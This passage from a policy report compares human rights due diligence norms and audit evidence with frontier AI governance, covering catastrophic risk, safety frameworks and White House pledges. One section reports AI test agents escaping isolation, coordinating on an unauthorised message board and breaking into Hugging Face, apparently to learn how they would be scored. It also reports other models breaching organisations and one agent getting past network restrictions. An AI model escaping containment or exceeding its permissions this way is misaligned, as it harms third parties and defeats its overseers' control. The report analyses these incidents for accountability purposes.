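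Companies improved more at identifying human rights risks than at acting on them. The share that identified risks in their own operations rose from 30 to 42 per cent, but the share that showed how they acted on the most serious ones rose only from 16 to 18 per cent. The share that showed how they acted on the most serious risks in their supply chains stayed at 16 per cent. The share with a complaints channel that their suppliers' workers could use rose from 48 to 68 per cent, but the share that explained how users had helped to design or review the channel fell from 8 to 6 per cent.

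Buying practices hardly changed. When a buyer places a large order late or changes it at the last minute, the factory often makes its staff work overtime. Of the 181 companies that WBA assessed on this, 158 gave no evidence of responsible purchasing, such as paying suppliers on time.

Some companies changed much faster. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2023 Insights Report* (2023) singles out 12, including Amazon and Puma. Only one of the 12 had assessed its most serious human rights risks at the start, and ten did five years later. The Alliance picked these companies because they had improved, so they show that a willing company can move quickly, but we can learn little from them about what makes a company willing.

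The benchmark has two weaknesses as evidence about the UNGPs. It relies on what companies publish, so a company that reports well may score better than one that does more but reports less. It also has no comparison group, because the UNGPs apply to every company. WBA can show that companies changed, but some of them might have changed anyway.

### The Commission's study and the 2026 results

The European Commission ordered a study of due diligence while considering whether to make it compulsory. *Study on due diligence requirements through the supply chain* (Smit, Bright and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 334 businesses of all sizes, two-thirds of them with 1,000 or more employees. About 37 per cent said they carried out due diligence on all human rights and environmental impacts, and another 34 per cent said they did so in certain areas, such as health and safety. Only about 16 per cent covered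 their whole value chain, and most of those doing due diligence went no further than their direct suppliers.

The figures for businesses in general are probably lower. Just over half the respondents worked in corporate responsibility or sustainability, and companies interested in the subject are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire. Smit and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 companies, published in 2016, in which more than half had never had a dedicated human rights due diligence process.

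The companies also used fairly light methods, relying most on contract clauses, codes of conduct and audits, and least on dropping a supplier or investment. They named reputation, investors and consumers as their main reasons for acting and ranked legal requirements last, presumably because few laws required due diligence at the time.

The European Commission's study shows that most companies were far from meeting the UNGPs more than eight years after the Human Rights Council endorsed them. A group of civil society organisations responded in *Release of European Commission study into supply chain due diligence* (2020) that the results "unequivocally affirm that voluntary measures are failing", but the study cannot show what companies would have done without the UNGPs.

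In the latest round of the World Benchmarking Alliance's (WBA) *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark*, in 2026, 80 per cent of the roughly 100 companies had improved since the previous round. These scores are not comparable with the earlier averages, because WBA chose to focus on companies that were already ahead of their peers. Even in this group, 87 per cent wrote human rights into their suppliers' contracts, while only 39 per cent committed to responsible purchasing. Only 10 per cent examined whether their business model created risks. For a frontier developer, that would mean asking whether its release schedule leaves enough time for testing.

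WBA's wider assessment of 2,000 companies better reflects ordinary practice. In 2024, 80 per cent scored zero on the first steps of due diligence, according to WBA's *80% of companies fail on human rights due diligence*. In 2026, fewer than 10 per cent assessed human rights risks in their supply chains. The food industry did worse than before on a separate benchmark of efforts against forced labour, with 45 companies averaging 15 points out of 100, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *Agri-food companies' business practices exacerbate vulnerability of millions of workers* (2026).

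Cole (2026), in *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us*, found that American companies had mostly kept their human rights policies despite a less friendly political climate. But the American companies in WBA's smaller benchmark averaged 34 out of 100 on due diligence, compared with 52 for companies from Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. WBA's 2024 analysis found no due diligence among the Chinese companies it covered. Nine of the ten frontier developers are American or Chinese. These results are not encouraging, though AI developers could do better, since the companies in the benchmark mostly make physical goods.

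The technology industry shows the same gap between policy and process. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *WBA benchmarks find fewer than 10% of world's most influential companies assess* (2026), 38 per cent of major technology companies publish principles for ethical AI, but none disclose the results of their human rights impact assessments. WBA must be applying a strict test, because Meta and Google have published assessments of particular products.

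### Cosmetic compliance or slow progress

Ingrid Landau, an Australian labour lawyer, argued in 2019 that human rights due diligence risks becoming "cosmetic compliance", in which a company sets up the right procedures but carries on much as before. Due diligence is mainly a process, and the standards let companies decide what it requires. Companies therefore have an incentive to choose the interpretation that disrupts their business least, and the people harmed have little say in whether that is enough. Landau thought that laws making due diligence compulsory could have the same problem if regulators checked only that the procedures existed.

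WBA's figures fit her argument well. Companies have made the most progress on measures they can take at headquarters, such as putting someone in charge of human rights, and the least on those that cost money or slow production.

Defenders of the UNGPs say this judges them too early and by the wrong test. Ruggie never expected them to transform companies on their own. He presented them as "a common global platform for action" that governments, companies, investors and campaigners could build on step by step. On this view, companies would adopt policies first and learn to carry out due diligence later, while governments wrote due diligence into law.

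There is evidence for this too. The share of companies in the benchmark that had committed to the UNGPs, the OECD Guidelines or a similar standard rose by 18 points to 44 per cent between their first and latest assessments. The companies, lawyers and campaigners whom Smit and colleagues asked about a new law disagreed about a great deal, but they agreed that it should keep the UNGPs' idea of due diligence. The 28 Japanese companies in the benchmark more than doubled their use of every due diligence step, which WBA attributes largely to non-binding guidelines that the Japanese government issued in 2022. Japan is therefore probably the best example in the data of soft law having an effect, although the companies' European customers and investors were pressing for similar things at the time and may explain part of the increase.

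WBA also found that companies that improved their management systems improved in other areas. The changes in management systems account for 47 per cent of the variation in the other improvements. If that relationship is causal, setting up procedures at headquarters is a step towards better conduct. But WBA takes both measures from the companies' own publications, so a company that starts to report more will appear to improve on both.

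The defenders' argument is hard to prove wrong, because any progress supports it and any lack of progress can be explained by saying that it is still early. The defenders are probably right that the UNGPs have given governments and companies a common vocabulary, and Landau is probably right that most companies have changed their conduct much less than their paperwork. For frontier AI, the defenders' timescale is the bigger problem. The benchmark shows a few points of improvement over up to five years, and a developer may replace its main model several times in that period.

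### What factory audits achieve

Research on factory audits gives more direct evidence of what companies do, because auditors look at working conditions in factories as well as at company reports. Clothing and shoe companies began writing codes of conduct for their suppliers in the 1990s, after campaigners exposed child labour and dangerous conditions in the factories that made their goods.

Nike, which had received some of the worst publicity, later gave its audit records to researchers. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) used data on more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. Nike's own staff had audited 575 of these factories in depth. They announced the audits beforehand and typically spent 48 hours on each, scoring the factory on more than 80 items. Scores averaged 65 out of 100 and ranged from about 20 to 90. Factories in the Americas averaged 77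 and those in South Asia 58.

Much of this variation was related to where a factory was. Other things equal, factories scored about two points higher in a country that ranked ten percentile points higher on an index of the rule of law. Each extra visit from Nike's staff was associated with a score about half a point higher. Factories that depended more on Nike did worse, and one that worked only for Nike scored between 4 and 9 points lower than one that did hardly any work for it. Apparently, having a large customer is not enough to improve conditions, but these comparisons were made at one point in time and do not show what would happen if a factory changed its customers.

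Locke and colleagues concluded that monitoring alone produced only limited results. Conditions improved significantly where factories also got help to address the causes of the problem by scheduling work better and improving quality and efficiency.

In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) studied thousands of audits in 66 countries by one of the world's largest auditing companies to learn which factories improve from one audit to the next. Factories improved more where outsiders such as the press and campaign groups could put pressure on them, where the buyer took a cooperative approach to monitoring, and where the auditors were highly trained. Auditor training helped most when the buyer was cooperative, and made no measurable difference where outside pressure was already strong. In a revised version, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) added that suppliers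 improved more when their buyers had more to lose from exposure.

These results can help in designing an inspection system, but they don't show whether audits work, because every factory in the data was audited. Audit scores can also be misleading. Locke and colleagues heard from suppliers who moved their fire extinguishers depending on which brand's inspector was coming. Hugill and colleagues reviewed earlier studies that found health and safety improving faster than workers' freedom to form unions. Inspectors may easily miss a worker's fear of joining a union, which is harder to see than a blocked fire exit.

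Commercial rewards for good conduct are small. Distelhorst and Locke's *Does Compliance Pay?* found that factories which reached compliance with a buyer's standards received about 4 per cent more orders a year, mainly in clothing, where campaigners have been most active. The extra orders may not cover the cost of shorter hours and higher wages.

### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working for foreign buyers had inspected some of its factories but had not checked whether the building was sound. Large cracks had appeared the day before, but managers told the workers to come in anyway.

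Within weeks, European clothing companies and two global trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. It was a contract, unlike the codes that came before it, and it committed the brands to four things:

- independent engineers would inspect every factory that supplied them
- the Accord's staff would publish the results for each factory
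- the brands would make sure that factories could afford the repairs
- the brands would stop buying from factories that refused to make them

The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises. They did so twice, and one of the two brands settled in 2018 for $2.3 million.

The engineers inspected about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. By the time the first agreement ended in 2018, the factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections. This is evidence that conduct changed and, to some extent, that outcomes improved, since stronger columns make a building safer. No Bangladeshi garment factory has had a disaster on a similar scale since, but such disasters are so rare that this proves little.

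The contract may not be the only reason for the Accord's results. Walmart, Gap and other North American retailers refused to join the Accord and set up their own inspection scheme, which gave unions no comparable right to take them to arbitration. In 2018 that scheme reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of the required repairs. Each group assessed its own results, and the schemes' effects are difficult to separate because they shared some factories and worked in the same country under the same public scrutiny. Both schemes had engineering inspections, published results and many buyers acting together.

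The economist Laura Boudreau provided the strongest evidence on the narrower question of whether enforcing a safety law changes what factories do. She worked with the North American scheme to enforce a Bangladeshi law on safety committees in a randomly chosen subset of 84 factories. Enforcement made factories more likely to obey the law and slightly improved safety, without significantly reducing wages, jobs or productivity. Only the better-managed factories improved. In badly managed ones, workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

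### Would the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

Few complaints to National Contact Points led to remedy, and the factory research suggests some reasons. Companies changed most when outsiders could see the harm, inspectors could check the repairs, buyers acted together and someone could enforce the promise. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than the clothing industry did.

The main advantage of soft law for frontier AI is that there are so few developers. The brands in the Accord had to change about 1,600 factories that they did not own. A frontier developer trains and tests its own models, so its managers can make testing more thorough without persuading a supplier in another country. Data labelling is an exception, because developers often buy it from contractors in poorer countries, much as Nike buys shoes. Campaigners and journalists also have only about ten companies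 to watch, and the American ones at least are well known, which should help if Short and colleagues are right that exposure matters.

But a company's abuses can be exposed only if someone finds out about them. After Rana Plaza, campaigners searched the rubble for clothing labels to show which brands had bought from the factories, and the families of the dead could tell reporters what had happened. People harmed by a biased model may not know that a model was involved. The developer's staff are best placed to see risks in a new model, but they have not always been free to speak. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

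Inspection would be harder too. Engineers broadly agree on what makes a concrete column safe, and they can return later to check the same column. Experts disagree about which tests show that a model is safe, and a developer may have changed the model by the time anyone publishes the results. Outside testers usually need the developer's permission to see a model before its release, so they depend on the company they are assessing, much like the auditors whom factories and brands paid. The distinction between blocked fire exits and freedom to join a union probably applies here too. An outsider could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised much more easily than whether its managers would take a bad result seriously.

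Buyers could do more than they have. The Nike data suggest that one important customer achieves little alone, so a single hospital group or ministry would probably not change OpenAI's practices. The Accord's brands made the same demands together, so a factory that refused could not just sell to another of them. This supports the UN Working Group's suggestion that AI buyers act together. They could require independent inspection and published results, but this would work only if they were willing to do without the model.

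Legal backing is associated with better results in most of this research, from studies of Nike's factories to WBA's benchmark. In countries with laws on human rights due diligence, 29 per cent of companies acted on risks in their supply chains, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere. These companies may have been more careful to begin with, but they also improved by 11 points while the others declined. Where there is no law, a contract like the Accord is the obvious alternative. The Accord worked partly because unions could sign it for the people at risk and take a brand to arbitration. Unions could do the same for data labellers, but it is much less clear who could do it for everyone a dangerous model might harm, unless governments or large customers signed on the public's behalf.

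Timing is the hardest condition to meet. Unions and campaigners proposed a binding agreement on factory safety in Bangladesh in 2011, two years before the Rana Plaza disaster. It needed four companies to take effect, but by the end of 2012 only the American clothing group PVH and the German retailer Tchibo had signed. Although a fire at the Tazreen factory killed more than 110 workers that November, the other brands signed only after Rana Plaza, which killed ten times as many.

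## Whether rights-based norms cover catastrophic and loss-of-control risk

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society. For example, a model might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon. Waiting for a disaster before acting, as most clothing brands did in Bangladesh, would be a far worse mistake with this kind of risk. A related worry is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop them.

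The UNGPs mention neither risk, and the OECD's AI guidance does not use the words "catastrophic" or "loss of control". Anyone who wants to apply these norms to either risk therefore has to show that they already cover it, usually through the right to life.

### The argument from the right to life

The argument has four premises:

1. Companies should avoid harming the right to life.
2. A risk of mass death is a potential adverse impact on that right.
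3. A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe and least reversible.
4. Mass death is about as severe and irreversible as harm can be.

If all four are true, a developer whose models could foreseeably cause mass death should put preventing it at the top of its list.

The first premise is the easiest to defend. The rights that companies should respect include those in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and Article 6 of the covenant protects the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, interprets this right broadly in its *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, as protection from any act or omission that is intended or could be expected to cause an unnatural or premature death.

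The Committee told governments to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from companies, and said that a government can violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. It said governments must also regulate companies on their territory whose activities have a direct and foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. On that view, the United States has a duty to consider what an American model might do to people in India, but the United States has long argued that the covenant protects only people on its own territory. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

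These gaps do not excuse companies, because their responsibility under the UNGPs does not depend on what governments have accepted. That responsibility is narrower than a government's duty, however. A developer should make sure that its own models do not help to start a pandemic, but it does not have to defend the world against pandemics.

### Is a risk of mass death an adverse impact?

The second premise needs more support, because human rights bodies spend most of their time on harm that has already happened. The best precedent concerns nuclear weapons. The UN Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 14* (1984) counted their design, testing and possession among the greatest threats to the right to life, and warned that they might be used through human or mechanical error as well as in war.

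The 2018 comment replaced the one from 1984 and also covers other weapons of mass destruction. The UN Human Rights Committee found that using or threatening to use such weapons violates the right to life, according to IALANA's *UN Human Rights Committee Atomwaffen und das Recht auf Leben* (2019), a summary from an association of lawyers who campaign against nuclear weapons. Governments should also consider the right to life whenever they study or develop new weapons, and the Committee opposes autonomous weapons unless their use complies with Article 6.

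The Committee has therefore accepted that a technology can threaten the right to life before it kills anyone. A biological weapon designed with a chatbot's help would still be a weapon of mass destruction. An AI system that caused mass death without anyone intending it is harder to fit into this reasoning, and the nearest parallel is probably the 1984 worry about accidental nuclear war. One comment can also support only so much. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's record of the drafting debate, the Chair reminded members that they were writing about the right to life and could not address every possible link to it.

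The UNGPs themselves are more helpful, because the United Nations commentary on Principle 17 defines human rights risks as a company's potential adverse impacts and says that companies should prevent or mitigate them. A company can therefore have risks to assess before any harm has occurred.

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to bring human rights and catastrophic risk together. It offered advice for the voluntary risk framework that NIST, the US standards agency, was then writing. It extended a NIST scale for rating the size of an impact with factors that could lead to catastrophe, and it turned human rights guidance into steps for developers.

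Barrett and colleagues gave two reasons for treating human rights and catastrophic risk together. Harms to individuals can add up to a catastrophe, for instance if many hospitals and banks rely on one model and it fails in all of them at once. Catastrophes also tend to hurt disadvantaged people most. Both reasons are sound, but the document covers the two subjects in separate sections, and a developer could follow one and neglect the other. The argument from the right to life connects them more closely, because it makes catastrophe the most serious human rights harm on a developer's list.

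### Victims whom nobody can name

Human rights assessment is meant to identify specific impacts on specific people, but nobody can identify in advance who would die in a future pandemic. Critics could say that a danger to everyone in general is a matter for public policy, and that human rights norms add little.

Rights-based norms can cover a risk even when its potential victims cannot be identified in advance. The owner of a chemical plant near a city does not know which residents a leak would kill, but few people would say that the residents' right to life is irrelevant until a leak happens. A pandemic threatens the same right for many more people. Consulting them is harder, but the United Nations suggests alternatives when direct consultation is impossible, such as consulting independent experts and human rights defenders. Developers already talk to experts on biological weapons and cybersecurity,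 although they usually choose the experts themselves.

Loss of control without mass death is harder to cover. AI systems might, for example, gain lasting influence over a government without killing anybody. The right to life would not help much, but the covenant also protects the right to take part in public affairs and peoples' right to self-determination. Those rights probably cover such a case, though lawyers would have much less precedent to draw on.

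### People who do not exist yet

Many people who worry about human extinction are concerned mainly about the loss of future lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 per cent of people, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Rights-based norms cannot easily cover this loss, because people who never come into existence have no rights for a company to infringe.

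The 2018 comment mentions future generations in connection with climate change, but these are people who will exist and have to live with the damage. On a rights-based view, the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing all of it is about 80 million more deaths, which is horrifying but not the difference Parfit had in mind.

This does not matter for most decisions, because a threat to eight billion living people would top any list of risks. It could matter to a developer choosing between work on a risk that might kill a tenth of humanity and work on a much smaller risk of extinction. The UNGPs give no reason to favour the second, so someone who agrees with Parfit would need to find one elsewhere.

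### Unknown probabilities and no number

The third premise has an awkward consequence if the UNGPs are read literally. Their definition of severity leaves out likelihood, so any imaginable doomsday, however far-fetched, would rank above every real harm.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will help cause an event that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, which clearly deserves attention ahead of most other problems. If the chance were one in a trillion, the expected toll would be 0.00001 deaths, and it would make no sense to put that ahead of a man imprisoned because a model misidentified him.

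The sensible solution is to apply the ranking only to reasonably foreseeable harm, which is the test the Committee used for threats to life. Frontier developers would find it hard to argue that catastrophe is unforeseeable, because they have written about it themselves. In 2025 OpenAI rewrote its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, around "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tests its models for the ability to cause such harm, so it has evidently foreseen it.

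The UNGPs set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so two developers with the same evidence could reach opposite decisions while each claimed to have followed them. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, use a benchmark of one serious accident to a reactor's core in 10,000 years of operation. Barrett and colleagues suggested checking a developer's process when nobody can measure the probability. An auditor could see whether the developer looked for ways its model could be misused and wrote down what it did about them.

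Auditing documents is useful but limited. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Japan before the Fukushima accident, safety problems persisted beneath formal compliance procedures, partly through what two researchers called "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An auditor checking documents might well have been satisfied. The lack of a numerical threshold is therefore a weakness. It makes the norms vague about catastrophic risk, but they still apply.

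### Harm before release

Some of the worst risks from frontier AI may arise before a model's launch. Human rights assessments of technology usually concern products, which can give the impression that the norms apply only from launch. Kierans and colleagues point out that someone could steal a model during development, or that the model could escape its developer's control. They also cite research suggesting that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, partly to speed up work on the next ones.

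The norms cover a developer's internal use of its models. The UNGPs apply to a company's "activities", which include omissions and are not limited to sales, and they call for due diligence as early as possible in a new activity. The OECD is more explicit and tells developers to consider, before deployment, theft of the model and misuse from internal use. If anything, internal use makes a developer's responsibility clearer, because no customer shares the blame.

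But outsiders have little chance of seeing it. Customers can complain if they notice that a model gives dangerous advice, but if the public has never heard of the model, only the developer's staff and any testers it lets in would know of a problem.

### Remedy that comes too late

Remedy is possible only if there are survivors, the company is solvent and there is some way to return to normal. Kierans and colleagues compare frontier AI with nuclear power, where the harm could exceed any industry's ability to pay for it. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available, so victims should receive money quickly, but the cap does not limit the damage itself.

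The UNGPs still cover catastrophic harm, since they treat potential harm as a matter for prevention and actual harm as a matter for remedy. If remedy is impossible, companies have to rely on prevention, and the harm takes higher priority because it is irreversible. However, the mechanisms that support these norms depend heavily on complaints after the event. NCP cases take more than two years on average, which is too slow to offer much protection against a pandemic.

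Complaints can also concern a risk of harm. The Telenor case was largely about whether the company had considered what might happen to its customers after it left Myanmar. A campaign group with enough evidence could similarly complain, before anyone was hurt, that a developer had tested a model too little.

### One company's restraint in a race

Frontier developers often say that slowing down would achieve little if other companies did not. If OpenAI delayed a dangerous model by a year, Google or DeepSeek might release something similar in the meantime, perhaps with weaker safeguards. On this view, a careful developer may do more good by staying ahead.

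Under the UNGPs, another company's bad conduct does not reduce a company's own responsibility, and doing good elsewhere does not make up for harm. The OECD also says that "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others". Courts have sometimes reasoned similarly about negligence. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but the owners were still at fault because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

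The reply is good but incomplete. A radio would have saved that tug's cargo whatever other tugs did, whereas one developer's restraint might not prevent a catastrophe and could conceivably make one more likely. The UNGPs let a company weigh the harm it would do by leaving a business relationship, and a developer could argue by analogy that it should weigh the effects of leaving the race. The developer would need evidence, because the argument is convenient for every developer that thinks itself the careful one.

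Because of competition, one company following these norms would therefore probably not achieve much, but that is only a weak reason for it to ignore them. The UNGPs encourage companies to increase their leverage by working with others. With ten or so frontier developers, cooperation is at least possible, although an agreement to slow down together could raise competition law questions.

### Whether the OECD Guidelines do better

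The OECD Guidelines avoid some of these problems because they do not rest on human rights alone. They define risk as the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society, so they cover damage to institutions without requiring anyone to decide whose rights a company has infringed. Their commitment to sustainable development also gives some weight to future generations. Because they consider likelihood, they do not rank every conceivable catastrophe first, but a developer could play down a real danger as unlikely.

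The OECD Guidelines also let a company weigh a safeguard against the benefits of deploying its system, so the argument about the race is easier to make under them than under the UNGPs. They do not set a numerical threshold either.

The AI guidance does, however, contain several passages that bear directly on extreme risk.

| Subject | What the OECD suggests | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Treat uses that make them easier to develop or obtain as potentially high-risk | It is one item in a list of examples |
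| Alignment, or making a model do what people intend | Apply the best available techniques | The only technique it names is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour |
| Scale of training | Consider a smaller or weaker model if the company is not confident of training a safe one at the planned scale | The company judges its own confidence |
| Theft | Secure the model's weights and watch for insider threats | It sets no standard of security |
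| Stopping | Cease development and deployment when significant harm is imminent or severe harm is occurring | It does not define "imminent" |

The suggestion about smaller models is the most interesting because it applies before the dangerous model exists. Governments rarely suggest in their norms that a company should consider building something less capable than it had planned, though here it is only something a company "could consider".

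The passage on stopping is firmer. It would work well for a chatbot that was encouraging users to harm themselves, since the developer could see the harm and switch off the system, but it suits catastrophic risk less well. A model that could help to design a pathogen may never look like an imminent danger, because the developer would not know that a terrorist was using it until the terrorist had succeeded, when withdrawing the model would no longer stop the pathogen.

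### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, and they were supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

In an investigation published in August, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be understanding how the evaluation would score them. This was a loss of control in a fairly literal sense, though not a catastrophe.

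It is unclear whether the attack was an adverse impact under the UNGPs, because human rights belong to people and Hugging Face is a company. The UNGPs would clearly cover a breach of its users' or employees' private data, but damage to a company's computers is not obviously a human rights matter. The OECD Guidelines fit better, since the OECD recommends due diligence on technology in general and its definition of an AI incident includes harm to property. The attack also revealed a potential impact that the UNGPs clearly cover, since agents that can break into Hugging Face might also break into a hospital.

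If there was an adverse impact, OpenAI caused it, because it chose the agents, set the task and ran the test. Causing harm does not require intention, so OpenAI's best defence, that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, would fail. Nor were the agents a customer or supplier whose independent decision came between OpenAI and the harm. If a developer could treat its own software as a third party, it would perversely bear less responsibility the less control it had. A security flaw at Hugging Face would not excuse OpenAI either.

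Due diligence would have started before the test. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack, so it should have asked what they might do to other companies if the isolation failed. It should also have considered what they might do together. The OECD warns that AI systems that are harmless alone can become dangerous when they interact without guardrails, and 1,200 agents sharing a message board are an extreme example. OpenAI could have tested the isolation with fewer or weaker agents first.

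Someone with the authority to stop the agents should have been watching them during the test. The OECD recommends a response plan that states who makes which decisions and which are automatic. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to establish that its agents were probably involved, which suggests its monitoring was inadequate.

Afterwards, OpenAI was responsible for helping to put things right and preventing a repetition. Remedy might have meant helping Hugging Face with repairs, paying its costs and telling anyone whose data the agents had seen. The OECD also mentions audits by independent panels, and the outside investigations that METR and Redwood Research published in August came close to that. That month OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some of its training.

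The pause was a reasonable response, but under Principle 20 a company should also check whether its response has worked. On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused much more of its work with its most capable models. The second incident was much less serious than the first, but it is evidence that the earlier measures were not enough.

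Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. Since then, no frontier developer has been able to claim that such an escape is unforeseeable.

### What frontier safety frameworks add

Under the UNGPs, developers should prevent harm, but the principles don't cover how to isolate 1,200 agents. Frontier safety frameworks are more specific about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It set High and Critical levels for each, with tests to show whether a model had reached them. Google DeepMind's framework also covers models that might interfere with people's attempts to direct them or shut them down, which is close to the definition of loss of control.

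| Question | Rights-based norms | Frontier safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms do they cover? | All harm to human rights; the OECD Guidelines add the environment, consumers and society | A short list of extreme harms |
| When should the developer act? | Whenever it finds actual or potential harm, starting with the most severe | When a model reaches a capability level that the developer has set |
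| How precise are the safeguards? | Mostly general | More specific, and often tied to each level |
| Whom should it consult? | People at risk, or independent experts in their place | Mainly its own staff and outside testers |
| Does a rival's conduct matter? | It does not reduce the company's responsibility | Some frameworks let the developer relax its commitments |
| What happens after harm? | The company provides remedy if it caused or contributed to the harm | They contain little or nothing on remedy |

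The second row matters most in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's 2025 framework required strong safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development too for models at the Critical level. OpenAI did not classify any model as Critical for cybersecurity until September 2026, so its strictest requirements had not formally taken effect in July. The UNGPs have no such levels, so the agents' ability to attack other companies was reason enough for care, regardless of how OpenAI classified it.

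The frameworks are weakest in the row on rivals. OpenAI's 2025 framework let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Both companies had understandable reasons, but their commitments are now most likely to weaken when competition is closest.

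The United Nations lets companies include human rights due diligence in their wider risk management, provided that they consider risks to people as well as to themselves. A frontier safety framework could therefore be the part of due diligence that deals with the worst harms. The developer would also need to consult people outside its own circle, plan for remedy, and keep looking for danger in models below its thresholds.

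The frameworks could also make the norms easier to apply. An NCP has no staff who can judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and the UNGPs set no numerical threshold. But it could compare what a developer did with what it promised in its own framework. If a company had decided that a model with certain abilities needed particular safeguards, and then used the model without them, it would struggle to persuade an NCP that its due diligence had been adequate.

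## Government-brokered AI safety pledges compared with human rights soft law

Most developers wrote their own frontier safety frameworks only after promising two governments that they would. Governments have obtained three main sets of pledges from AI companies since 2023, and these are the closest thing to soft law made specifically for frontier AI.

### How a pledge works

In a government-brokered AI safety pledge, a government invites some companies, agrees on a short text with them and announces who has signed. The pledge has no legal force and covers only the signatories, so a rival that did not sign cannot break it. The Global Compact also depends on companies joining, but almost any company can apply, whereas a government chooses which companies to invite for a pledge.

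The main attraction for governments is speed. The White House announced its first AI pledge four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, while Ruggie needed six years to get from his appointment to the endorsement of the UNGPs. Companies get a say in the wording of a pledge and considerable freedom in how they carry it out. They may also gain a reputation they have not earned, which critics of the Global Compact call bluewashing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, warn that a public promise can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

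### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Only four of the ten frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) were among the 16 signatories.

The companies promised to:

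1. test their models by attacking them, known as red-teaming, with help from outside experts
2. share information about risks with governments and each other
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognise sound and images made by AI
6. publish what their models can do, where they fall short and what they should not be used for
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
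8. use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

In the first and most detailed commitment, the companies agreed to check whether their models could help with biological or chemical weapons, hack, or copy themselves, and whether the models were biased.

The July version of the pledges applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

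The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Nobody set up a way to check whether they did. The Trump administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

### How well the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's words, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

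The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Meta scored 67 per cent, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for those that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better. The pledge may therefore have changed little, but the study has no comparison group to test this.

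Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their results. The figures differ only because Palantir gets zero in one calculation and full marks in the other. Either way, most of the companies had published nothing showing that they were keeping this promise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government, by letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

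These scores could be too low or too high. Companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, so a low score may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than a lack of action, particularly on security, where there can be good reasons not to disclose. But 14 of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, although half of the 16 did not make models that produce either. The scoring was also generous about vague promises. For example, Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

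Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Berliner and Prakash found a similar preference for easy, visible measures among the Global Compact's American members.

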